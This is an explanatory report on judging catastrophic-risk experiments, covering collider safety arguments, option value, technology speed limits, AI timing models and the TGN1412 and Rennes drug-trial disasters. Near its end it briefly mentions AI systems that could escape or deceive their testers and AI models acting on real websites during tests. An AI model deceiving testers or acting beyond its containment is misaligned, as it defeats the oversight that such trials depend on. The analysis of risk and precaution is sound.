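In a note added in 2015, Kent found a related weakness in the bounds that Jaffe and colleagues drew from the Moon's survival. The bounds correspond to a rate at which cosmic rays would have produced, on average, one dangerous strangelet during the Moon's lifetime. The Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving at that rate, so its survival is not strong evidence that the true rate is lower. The usual 95% standard would make the bounds about three times higher, for the same reason that the bound after *n* safe trials is 3/*n* and not 1/*n*.

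The figure of 120 deaths for RHIC comes from an upper bound, which is the highest risk that the evidence leaves open, and Kent stressed that the true risk may well be zero. He argued that these bounds could not justify the experiment without the theoretical arguments. Jaffe and colleagues came to accept this. They withdrew their reassuring descriptions of the bounds, declined to say what risk would be acceptable, and rested their case on physics. Kent thought that position might be defensible, but he understood that the US government had authorized RHIC partly on the basis of the original version, and he knew of no attempt to get a new authorization.

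Kent derived an acceptable level of risk from British rules for nuclear waste, which limit the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people to one in a million. Scaled up to the world's population, the same standard allows a risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or 10⁻²² if future generations count. Some physicists and officials preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an unavoidable risk does not justify adding an avoidable one, just as a factory that killed 10,000 people a year would hardly be excused because they would all have died eventually.

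### What if black holes do not evaporate?

The reasons for ruling out dangerous black holes have changed. In 1999 Frank Wilczek, one of Brookhaven's four reviewers, argued that colliders could not make black holes at all. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions. If space has extra dimensions, gravity may be much stronger at very short distances, and the LHC might just be able to make tiny black holes.

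Most physicists still saw no danger, because Stephen Hawking had shown in the 1970s that black holes should radiate away their energy, so a tiny one would vanish almost at once. Hawking's result had wide support, but no experiment had detected the radiation directly. Giddings and Mangano therefore examined what would happen if Hawking were wrong, in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008).

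Most of the black holes would start with an electric charge. The Earth would stop the lighter charged ones that cosmic rays produced, and the Sun would stop the heavier ones. Both have survived, which is good evidence that charged black holes are harmless. Neutral ones are harder to rule out as a danger, because even the Sun might not stop them.

For neutral black holes, Giddings and Mangano divided the possible theories by the distance at which unusually strong gravity returns to its familiar form. If that distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is roughly the radius of an atom), a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the black hole consumed the planet. If the distance is more than about 15 ångströms, cosmic rays hitting white dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of stars, would have made black holes that the white dwarfs were dense enough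 to stop. Those black holes would have destroyed the white dwarfs long ago, yet astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so every possible distance is covered by at least one of the arguments.

Giddings and Mangano also assumed that a black hole would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside a star, much as the 1946 physicists had exaggerated the gains from fusion. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Their argument is a much better reply than repeating that black holes evaporate, because it holds even if they don't. However, it does not automatically extend to larger machines. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

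### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Kent's strictest standard was a risk of 10⁻²² per year. A written argument probably couldn't establish a risk that low, because people make mistakes in arguments much more often than that.

Ord and colleagues put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. If the catastrophe happens, it happens either when the argument is sound or when it is not, so

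P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability of two things both happening is the probability of the second multiplied by the probability of the first given the second. Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X given A, this makes

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A safety report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose that it is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Then

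P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The formula gives a chance of about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure of 10⁻⁹. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the reported figure would hardly change the result. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Replacing 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the formula still gives about one in a million.

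Uncertainty about an argument can raise or lower the resulting estimate, but it is more likely to raise an estimate of one in a billion, because almost every other possible probability is higher.

The chance that such an argument is flawed can be estimated from error rates in other work. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the top ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, although they have every reason to be careful. These figures are only a rough guide, because physicists writing a safety report do different work and have longer to check it. Longer arguments have more places to go wrong. Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to reach their bound, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of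 an error somewhere in the argument.

Ord and colleagues distinguish three sources of error. The calculation may be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric. The model may leave something out, as at Castle Bravo. The underlying theory may also be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but he couldn't account for heat from radioactivity because nobody had discovered it yet.

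The least certain number in the formula is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. In an illustrative calculation for the LHC, Ord and colleagues assumed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. P(X|not A) would then have to be below about 0.15%. They said that nobody had given good grounds for assuming a value that low, and that the existing report should not be treated as final.

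This may overstate the risk from the LHC. A flawed argument often has a true conclusion, and physicists had general reasons to think the collider safe before anyone wrote a report about it, so P(X|not A) could easily be far below 0.15%. But anyone who claims this should give reasons, and those reasons could also be flawed.

### What more arguments and more reviewers can do

A second argument helps if it would still hold even if the first one failed. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The total risk in the example then falls from one in a million to about two in a billion.

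Now suppose that both arguments rely on an assumption that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being false. Adding more arguments that rely on it cannot bring the risk below about one in 10 million. Kent had this concern about combining the theoretical case for RHIC with the cosmic-ray bounds, since the bounds used some of the same theory. Giddings and Mangano's argument from old white dwarfs is better because it uses well-tested physics and does not need black holes to evaporate. A reviewer should check what each argument assumes before drawing confidence from the number of arguments.

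Outside reviewers are good at finding errors in calculations, especially if they redo the work without looking at the original. They can also find gaps in a model. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case had ignored survivorship bias. But a reviewer with the same education as the researchers is likely to miss the same things they do. No referee could have told Kelvin about radioactivity when he first estimated the Earth's age, because it had not yet been discovered.

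The reviewers' task also matters. The four physicists that Brookhaven's director chose were experts on collisions, and their physics held up much better than their remarks about acceptable risk. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, wanted a second team to attack the safety case, and Ord and colleagues later recommended several rounds of criticism between two such teams. This can make a flaw less likely to go unnoticed, but if the teams miss one, the damage depends on how the researchers build and run the experiment.

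### Would the formula condemn every experiment?

Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. If every safety argument might be flawed and humanity's survival is at stake, it may seem that nobody should drop one.

Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to end the world, so holding on to it is just as likely to do so as dropping it, and the two remote risks cancel out. This reply doesn't work for making mirror bacteria, because biologists have described in some detail how those could cause a catastrophe, and nobody has described a comparable one that could result from not making them. So the reviewer should ask whether there is a specific mechanism for harm, and whether refusing the experiment carries a similar danger. The absence of a known mechanism is more reassuring for pencils, which people have dropped billions of times, than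 for an experiment under conditions that nobody has explored.

The formula also makes little practical difference when the stakes are ordinary. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is not worth a committee's time, but the same chance of a billion deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. The formula also gives only a probability, which someone still has to weigh against the benefits of going ahead.

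Ord and colleagues accept that their own reasoning might be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and that one should believe the reported risk of one in a billion. If there is a 10% chance that the right figure is instead one in a million, the overall estimate is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

A related complaint is that anyone could block any project by alleging a large enough disaster, however unlikely. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares decisions about AI with the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, replies that the complaint does not apply to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. Critics can fairly say that those probabilities are guesses, but the engineers who warned against launching *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on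 either, and somebody still had to decide whether to launch.

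## Choose between acting now, waiting and running a small trial

After estimating how bad the worst outcome could be and how likely it is, a reviewer still has to consider whether to approve the experiment now, wait or start with a small trial. Researchers may know next year whether the experiment is safe, or a smaller version may show this now. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, first for dams and wild land and more recently for AI.

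### A worked example

Suppose a new technique has a 5% chance of being unsafe. An experiment with it brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and a permanent loss of 100 if it is unsafe. Gains and losses that come next year count 0.9 times as much as those that come this year, because people usually prefer to have a benefit sooner. The reviewer can let the researchers act now or make them wait a year. The researchers could also run a small trial this year, which would bring no gain but would show whether the technique is safe. They would then go ahead next year only if it was.

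| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 | 4.5 |
| Wait, and time reveals the answer | 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 | 8.55 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0.9 × 4.5 | 4.05 |
| Run a trial that risks a tenth of the harm | 8.55 − 0.05 × 10 | 8.05 |
| Run a trial that risks all of the harm | 8.55 − 0.05 × 100 | 3.55 |

Acting now has a positive expected value, so a reviewer who had to make a final decision today should approve the experiment. But if the answer will arrive within a year anyway, waiting has nearly twice the expected value, because the delay reduces the gain by a tenth and lets the researchers avoid the loss entirely. If they learn nothing during the year, they have lost only time.

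A small trial helps only if the harm it risks is also small. A trial that risks a tenth of the harm is nearly as good as waiting for an answer, but one that risks all of it is the worst choice in the table, because it carries the full danger of the real experiment and delivers the gain a year later. Planting a single field of the self-spreading grass would risk all of the harm, because the grass could spread beyond the field.

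These conclusions depend on the inputs. If the chance of "unsafe" is *p*, acting now is worth 10 − 110*p* and waiting for a certain answer is worth 9 − 9*p*. Waiting is better once *p* exceeds about 1%, even though acting now has a positive expected value until *p* reaches about 9%.

With *p* back at 5%, waiting for the answer is better than acting now if the permanent loss is more than 19. If the answer has only a chance *q* of arriving within the year, waiting is worth 4.05 + 4.5*q*, which is more than the 4.5 from acting now when *q* is above 10%. If the answer is certain to arrive but slow, it is worth waiting up to seven years for it.

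### The result of 1974

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in the same year, showed that this holds beyond one numerical example. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restated their argument in a simple two-period model. A planner can develop a tract of wild land now, or leave it and decide again later. Development is permanent. The planner knows this period's benefits, B₁, but next period's benefits, B₂, depend on something unknown, θ, such as whether a plant on the land has medical uses.

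Write 1 for developed land, 0 for wild land and E for an expected value. If the planner develops now, the land is developed in both periods, and the total is

V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

If the planner leaves the land alone and learns nothing, next period's choice has to be whichever option looks better on average:

V\*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

If the planner learns θ before choosing again, the choice can fit the facts:

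V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

Choosing the better option in each case gives an average at least as high as choosing the single option with the better average, so V̂(0) is at least as large as V\*(0). V(1) is the same with or without the new knowledge, because a planner who has already developed the land can't use it. The prospect of learning can therefore strengthen the case for leaving the land alone but never weaken it.

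Option value, also called quasi-option value, is the value of keeping the choice open until more knowledge arrives, given by V̂(0) − V\*(0). In the worked example it is 8.55 − 4.05 = 4.5. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) describes a closely related quantity as a "shadow tax" on acting now. The tax equals the expected loss, discounted to the present, from cases where the planner would later want to reverse the decision but couldn't. In the example it is 0.9 × 0.05 × 100, also 4.5. A planner who ignores future learning but subtracts this tax from the value of acting now will make the right choice.

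The tax is zero if nothing the planner could discover would change the decision. A reviewer who wants to postpone an experiment should therefore be able to name one finding that would lead them to cancel it and another that would lead them to approve it.

Fisher and Hanemann also worked out a partly hypothetical case. Botanists had found a wild relative of corn in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. It grows back every year without replanting, and breeders might be able to pass this trait on to farmed corn. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the area would bring any such benefit. The expected future benefits were $3.111 billion from development and only $0.763 billion from preservation, but the option value was still $0.328 billion. Developing at once was worthwhile only if this period's benefits from development exceeded those from preservation by more than that amount.

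The result still allows irreversible actions. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's statement that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which people should then weigh against the costs in the usual way. They add that option value corrects analyses that replace every uncertain quantity with its average. An analyst who has already allowed for learning would count it twice by adding it.

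### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

Arrow and Fisher assumed that the planner would learn about the land whether or not anyone developed it. This is learning by waiting, in which knowledge arrives over time while the activity stays at its present scale. In 1984 the economist Myrick Freeman objected that some knowledge comes only from going ahead, which is learning by doing. This can reverse Arrow and Fisher's conclusion, because a planner who waits will never get that knowledge.

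Fisher and Hanemann accepted the objection but thought it applied less often than it seemed to. An oil company can't tell whether there is enough oil under the seabed off California until it drills some wells. But researchers learn the medical value of a wild plant in the laboratory, not by clearing its habitat, and they can do that work while the land stays as it is. In Fisher and Hanemann's view, most disputes about preserving nature were like the plant case.

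They also asked how much development is needed to gain the knowledge. Freeman had assumed that even the smallest development would give the full answer. If it takes a large development to learn anything, the first step commits the planner to much of the harm. An applicant who says "we can only find out by trying" should therefore explain why no safer study would do and what the smallest trial is that could still give an answer.

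The answer need not be perfect. Suppose that the trial in the worked example risks a tenth of the harm but detects an unsafe technique only half the time. After a pass the researchers go ahead, and 2.5% of the time they do so with an unsafe technique. The trial is then worth

0.9 × (0.95 × 10 − 0.025 × 100) − 0.05 × 10 = 5.8,

which is still better than acting now. A trial that could not have revealed the harm at all would be worth much less than acting now, since the researchers would have taken a risk and lost a year for nothing. How to stage such trials is a matter of design.

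If a committee postpones an experiment, somebody has to study the risk in the meantime, as the grants for indirect evidence about mirror bacteria are meant to ensure. Otherwise the committee will face the same decision a year later with the same information.

### When learning does not favour caution

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked whether expecting better information always favours caution. It does when the first decision completely fixes the second, as in the all-or-nothing choice about land, and when a planner deciding how much farmland to pave for highways can pave more later but never less. But Epstein found no general answer for a person deciding how much to spend now, or for a company that has to buy machines before it knows its product's price.

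*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains the company's case. After the company learns the price, it can still hire workers but can no longer buy or sell machines. If workers can easily do the machines' job, the prospect of learning the price makes the company buy fewer machines. If they can't, it commits to more machines, because it would need them to take full advantage of a high price.

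Something similar can happen with harms that build up over time, such as those from asbestos, radiation and carbon dioxide, where the damage depends on past as well as present exposure (Gollier, Jullien and Treich 2000). A person who expects to learn how dangerous a substance is may reasonably accept more of it now and plan to cut back if it proves more harmful than expected. But early exposure can't be undone, which is a reason to accept less. Which reason is stronger depends partly on the person's attitude to risk. Narain and colleagues reply that economists have overstated how often the case for caution fails. Learning always favours caution when the published conditions hold, but it can also do so when they don't, and Narain and colleagues consider the real exceptions they found rather special.

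Most reviewers have to approve or refuse a proposal, and Epstein's answer is clear for a similar choice. They should be less confident when deciding how large an experiment should be.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, points out that the cost of a policy can be as irreversible as the harm it prevents, since some equipment has only one use. The economists Charles Kolstad and Robert Pindyck studied this problem in climate policy. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But a country that builds expensive equipment to cut them cannot recover the money if warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait. Deciding which reason is stronger requires estimating the size of both effects.

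Sometimes doing nothing is the irreversible choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, describe lakes polluted with sewage and other nutrients. The trout may recover if the pollution stops early enough, but later another species may have replaced them, and they may never return even in clean water. An authority that controls the pollution now can always allow it again, but if it waits, control may no longer help. The same reasoning applies to delaying an experiment that could produce a vaccine before an epidemic. The reviewer should ask which choice would be harder to undo, rather than assume it is always the experiment.

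### A speed limit for new technology

The person who decides how fast to go often wouldn't bear most of the harm. Suppose a company runs the experiment in the worked example and would suffer only a tenth of the loss. For the company, acting now is worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9 and waiting for the answer is worth 8.55, so it acts now, even though waiting is far better for society as a whole.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies what a regulator can do about this when people learn both by acting and by waiting. In its model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be beneficial or harmful. The company can stop, but it can't return to a smaller scale. It gets more of the gains than society does, or bears less of the harm. It also knows at least as much as the regulator, who can't tell what else the company has learned or exactly what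 it wants.

The regulator works out how quickly she would scale up the technology herself, knowing only what she knows now, and makes that pace the speed limit. The company pays nothing below the limit and may not exceed it. She raises the limit faster or slower depending on what she learns.

Koh and Sanguanmoo proved two theorems about this policy. The first is that no other system of taxes and limits guarantees a better result, whatever the company may have learned and however much it wants to proceed. The company might know nothing the regulator doesn't, and then she could do no better than to run the technology herself, so no policy can guarantee more than her own plan would achieve. If the company knows more, it may choose to go slower than the limit. Because it is keener to proceed than society is, anything alarming enough to slow the company is a good reason for society to slow down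 too. The regulator therefore never does worse than her own plan.

The second theorem assumes that the technology has finitely many levels. It shows that, among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator will not later want to replace. Economists call such a policy time-consistent. Time consistency matters because a company that expects a regulator to back down will plan for it.

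The theorems do not determine what the limit should be. They assume that the regulator can see how far the company has scaled up and can enforce the limit, and that the company is never more cautious than society. The guarantee also depends heavily on what the regulator knows. Suppose that in the worked example the company will learn the answer within a year but the regulator won't. To her, acting now is worth 4.5 and waiting is worth 4.05, so she allows the experiment at once. The company then goes ahead, and society gets 4.5 when it could have had 8.55. This outcome is consistent with the theorem, because no one could guarantee more than 4.5, but the shortfall is a good reason to fund regulators who can run their own tests.

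In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) explain why the limit should be firm. They consider technologies whose harm comes as a rare disaster, such as an engineered pandemic. Each period without a disaster makes the company slightly more confident, perhaps just enough to continue when a regulator with the same belief would stop. Under a steady tax, this could go on until the losses were enormous, whereas a hard limit ends it.

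This argument weakens one of Koh and Sanguanmoo's own conclusions. They write that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. What people learned from scaling is a fair example of learning by doing. But in their earlier paper, the lack of disasters so far is the kind of evidence that makes companies too confident.

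### Three models of AI adoption

Economists who agree that AI could do great harm disagree about how fast people should adopt it, largely because they make different assumptions about learning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assumed that society learns about the dangers over time, and found that adoption should start slowly and speed up later. If a disaster would do more damage when the technology is more productive, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

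Joshua Gans reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025). He assumed that people learn about the harms of AI by using it, so faster adoption reveals problems sooner. This is especially useful if people can stop using the technology once they discover a problem. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that each of these models includes only one of the two kinds of learning. Gans's assumption is realistic for faults that show up in ordinary use, such as bad advice from a chatbot. It is much less reassuring for a fault that would first appear as a catastrophe, because people would discover it only by suffering the full harm.

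In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones treated the risk as known and left out learning. His planner chooses how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has the same chance of causing human extinction every year. The philosopher Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the answer depends very strongly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of income is worth as much as the one before, the planner will run the AI for a long time. If rich people gain little from extra income, the planner should stop early, because people would be risking their lives for luxuries. The planner accepts much more risk if the AI also helps people live longer, because a longer life stays valuable to people who already have plenty of money.

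### The case against precaution

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a mild version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions would forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

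The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked the strong version in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He called it "trial without error" and argued that it would make people less safe, because they discover how to be safe mainly by trying things and correcting their mistakes. The same activity often brings both danger and safety. A jogger is more likely to have a heart attack during a run than while sitting down, but regular running lowers the risk over a lifetime. Wildavsky thought a society that refused every such risk would also become poorer and less able to deal with dangers it had failed to predict.

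Wildavsky was right about most technologies, and the worked example shows why. If the possible loss were 15 instead of 100, acting now would be worth 8.75, which is more than waiting a year for a certain answer, even though the technique is just as likely to be unsafe. Wildavsky favoured many small trials in which errors stay limited and people can learn from them. His argument does not support a trial in which the first error could leave nobody able to use the lesson. His dispute with supporters of precaution therefore depends mainly on the size of the possible loss and whether a trial can keep it small.

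Cass Sunstein made a different objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, which also kills people. An agency that delays a drug protects some patients from side effects while others die of the disease. People think the principle gives them guidance only because they look at one risk and ignore the others.

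This is a good objection to a rule that considers only whether harm is possible, but it is much weaker against a comparison of what each choice puts at stake and whether people could undo it. In the worked example, a year's delay reduces the expected gain from 9.5 to 8.55, a loss of 0.95. Acting now brings an expected loss of 5, and that loss would be irreversible. Delay would be the worse choice if it meant losing as much as the experiment risked, and some people believe this is true of AI.

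### Counting the deaths during a delay

Superintelligence would be AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Some researchers want to halt work towards it because it might kill everyone. Bostrom replies that 170,000 people already die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might cure. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

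His simplest calculation gives people now alive an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes that they would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live about 1,400 more years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, life expectancy rises when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

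An anonymous commenter in an online discussion, *Bostrom's Footnote 21 seems innocuous*, says that the 97% is not meant as an "acceptable" risk and that the simple model leaves out many important factors. This explanation is reasonable, although the heading of the paper's own table of these limits includes "Acceptable AI-risk". The calculation also compares launching now only with never launching. As the worked example showed, that can be misleading, because running an experiment now can be better than never running it and still worse than waiting.

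Bostrom's later models therefore allow a delay, during which safety research reduces the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for different starting risks and rates of progress. In the following figures, a future year of life has the same value as a present one.

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
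| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years |

Simple arithmetic is enough to check the middle of the table. If a 20% risk falls by a tenth in a year, to 18%, the chance of success rises from 80% to 82%, an improvement of one part in 40. But if people have an average of 40 years left and the death rate is constant, one person in 40 dies during that year. The gain and the loss are about equal, so a long wait isn't worthwhile. If a 50% risk falls by a tenth, to 45%, the chance of success rises from 50% to 55%, an improvement of one part in 10, and waiting is clearly better.

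That death rate is too high to use for a short delay. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or one person in 130. The average person has about 40 years left, but most people are young and their deaths will come later. With the real death rate, Bostrom's method would justify waiting years rather than months if a 20% risk fell by a tenth each year. The wait would last at least seven years, until the risk was below 10%.

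Other inputs change the answer as much. With a 50% risk and safety progress of 1% a year, the best choice in the table is to launch at once. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the best delay rises to 29 years, because the centuries they might gain count for much less. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately, and accounting for this risk aversion generally makes the best delay longer.

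The largest omission is future generations, which Bostrom deliberately leaves for later work. He considers only people who are alive now. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticizes him for publishing this half of the analysis first, when policymakers might act on it. Haggstrom also doubts that most people would accept anything like these risks for the chance of a very long life, and objects that Bostrom says nothing about asking for their consent.

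By a rough count of lives, how long a delay is justified depends heavily on whether future people count. The world has about 8.2 billion inhabitants, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves an expected 82 million of them, about as many as would die during a 16-month delay. If humanity's survival would also allow 100 billion people to be born, and their lives count equally, the same reduction saves more than a billion expected lives, about as many as would die during a 17-year delay. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, when future people are counted, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. People who give no weight to those who may never be born will reject the larger figure, and further research on AI could not settle that disagreement.

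Whoever makes the decision may also care about fewer people than Bostrom does. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish developers would accept a higher one. Speed limits are meant to correct the same gap between private and public interests.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest during the pause, because researchers can then test the real system. They should use the test results to decide when to end the pause. This plan combines learning by doing with learning by waiting, and it is sensible if an unreleased system can do little harm. If the system could escape or deceive its testers, building it is already a trial that risks the full harm, and the lowest value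 in the worked example applies.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Work could move to less careful developers or to secret military programmes. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance suddenly when it ended. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban. This last risk counts directly against waiting, because waiting has option value only if people can still go ahead later. A reviewer who recommends a delay can reduce this risk by setting a date for the next decision, naming the evidence it will depend on, and making someone responsible for collecting it.

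## Design the trial so that it can fail safely

How much harm a small trial risks depends on its design. Researchers have six main ways to limit the damage if something goes wrong. A reviewer should consider them in this order, because the early ones can remove the danger altogether rather than only manage it, as the later ones do.

### Six design choices

The safest design answers the question without the dangerous step. Computer models, old records or natural events may already provide the answer. One proposal for cooling the climate would imitate volcanoes by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. *Exploring Climate Cooling* (Symes, 2026) reports that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, supports a team developing drones to fly through real eruptions and study the particles. The volcanoes would erupt anyway, so the study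 adds almost no risk. However, a model or a natural parallel can leave out something important and still give a neat answer. The mistake is discovered only when someone compares the answer with reality, so a reviewer should ask whether the model gets known cases right.

If an experiment is necessary, researchers may be able to use a harmless substitute. Virologists can put the outer protein of a dangerous virus on a disabled one, which enters cells but cannot multiply. This lets them study how the protein works without risking an outbreak. But a substitute may differ from the real thing in the respect that matters. The test then shows no problem, and nobody discovers the mistake until they try the real thing.

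Shrinking the trial exposes fewer people or a smaller area and makes the project easier to abandon. But it doesn't help with the self-spreading grass or anything else that multiplies. The warning sign is an effect outside the area or group being tested.

Containment protects even against errors that nobody predicted, because a sealed room holds in whatever is released inside it. Its weak points are often things that nobody considered part of the barrier. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms near Pirbright, in southern England, where laboratories worked with the virus. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old drains into the soil, which construction vehicles then carried off the site. The first sign of the leak was sick cattle. Digital barriers can leak too, and some AI models have acted on real websites during tests. Someone therefore has to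 monitor what happens outside the barrier as well as inside it.

Staged testing lets researchers learn by doing while little is at stake. They move to a larger or less contained trial only after a smaller one has met preset conditions. Staging can fail suddenly, when a trial goes badly without warning after the previous one went well. It can also fail slowly, as people who have spent years on a project relax the conditions for moving on.

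Researchers should set their stopping rules before they start. Early signs of harm are usually ambiguous, and people who want a trial to succeed tend to find an innocent explanation for them. A useful rule specifies a measurement, a threshold and a person with the power to stop the trial. The rule has failed if the trial continues past the threshold, or if the harm is done before anyone can act.

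### TGN1412 and Rennes

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy young men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that the company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Six received the drug and two a placebo. A contractor's staff at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave the infusions about ten minutes apart.

TGN1412 acted on T cells, white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm* explains that T cells normally need two signals to become active, but the drug could activate them without the usual pair. Within about 90 minutes, all six men who received it were ill. Their T cells had released large amounts of cytokines, chemicals that immune cells use to signal to each other. *Immunopathogenesis and treatment of cytokine storm in COVID-19* lists the results: sudden fever, failing lungs and kidneys, dangerously low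 blood pressure and disordered clotting. Intensive care saved all six, but some had permanent injuries, and one man lost his toes and parts of several fingers.

TeGenero had already tested the drug on a substitute, monkeys, which tolerated 500 times the dose, weight for weight, that the men received. According to *Living in LALA land?*, scientists later pointed to differences between monkeys and humans in CD28, the molecule on T cells that the drug binds to. They also seem to have underestimated the role of the antibody's stem, which attaches to other immune cells. *TGN1412*, a review of the drug's history, concludes that the company had done too few tests on human cells. British government scientists later reproduced the reaction in a dish, but only after fixing the antibody to a surface, because it did little when floating freely. A safe way to answer the question had existed, but nobody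 knew how to set up the test until after the accident.

The first symptoms appeared after roughly an hour, when nearly everyone had already received an infusion. If the staff had dosed the men sequentially, treating one and waiting until the next day, they would have injured one person instead of six.

He would still have been just as ill, and only a lower dose could have helped him. TeGenero had chosen its starting dose by working down from one that did not harm monkeys. The alternative is to work up from the smallest dose likely to have any effect on human cells. Another company later gave the same antibody to volunteers in Russia, starting at a thousandth of the London dose, and saw no such reaction.

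An expert group led by Sir Gordon Duff investigated, and its recommendations strongly influenced later first-in-human trials, according to *Living in LALA land?*. For high-risk drugs, the group recommended leaving a gap between dosing one volunteer and the next, and basing the starting dose on the smallest expected effect. The European Medicines Agency included both ideas in a 2007 guideline.

A gap of a day would not have prevented the next disaster, which happened in January 2016 in Rennes, France, where the company Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474, a drug that acts on the nervous system. Earlier volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams, and others up to 20 milligrams a day for ten days, without serious harm. Six men in the next group took 50 milligrams a day. On the evening of the fifth day, one of them went to hospital. The next morning, the staff gave the other five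 their sixth dose. The first man died a week after falling ill, and four of the others also developed neurological symptoms.

The harm took several days of repeated doses to appear, so a volunteer dosed first as a safety check would have had to start at least that many days before the group. The gap between volunteers has to be longer than the delay before harm, but nobody knows that delay for a new drug. A rule that suspended dosing whenever a volunteer went to hospital would have spared the others one dose, though it is unclear whether that would have prevented their injuries.

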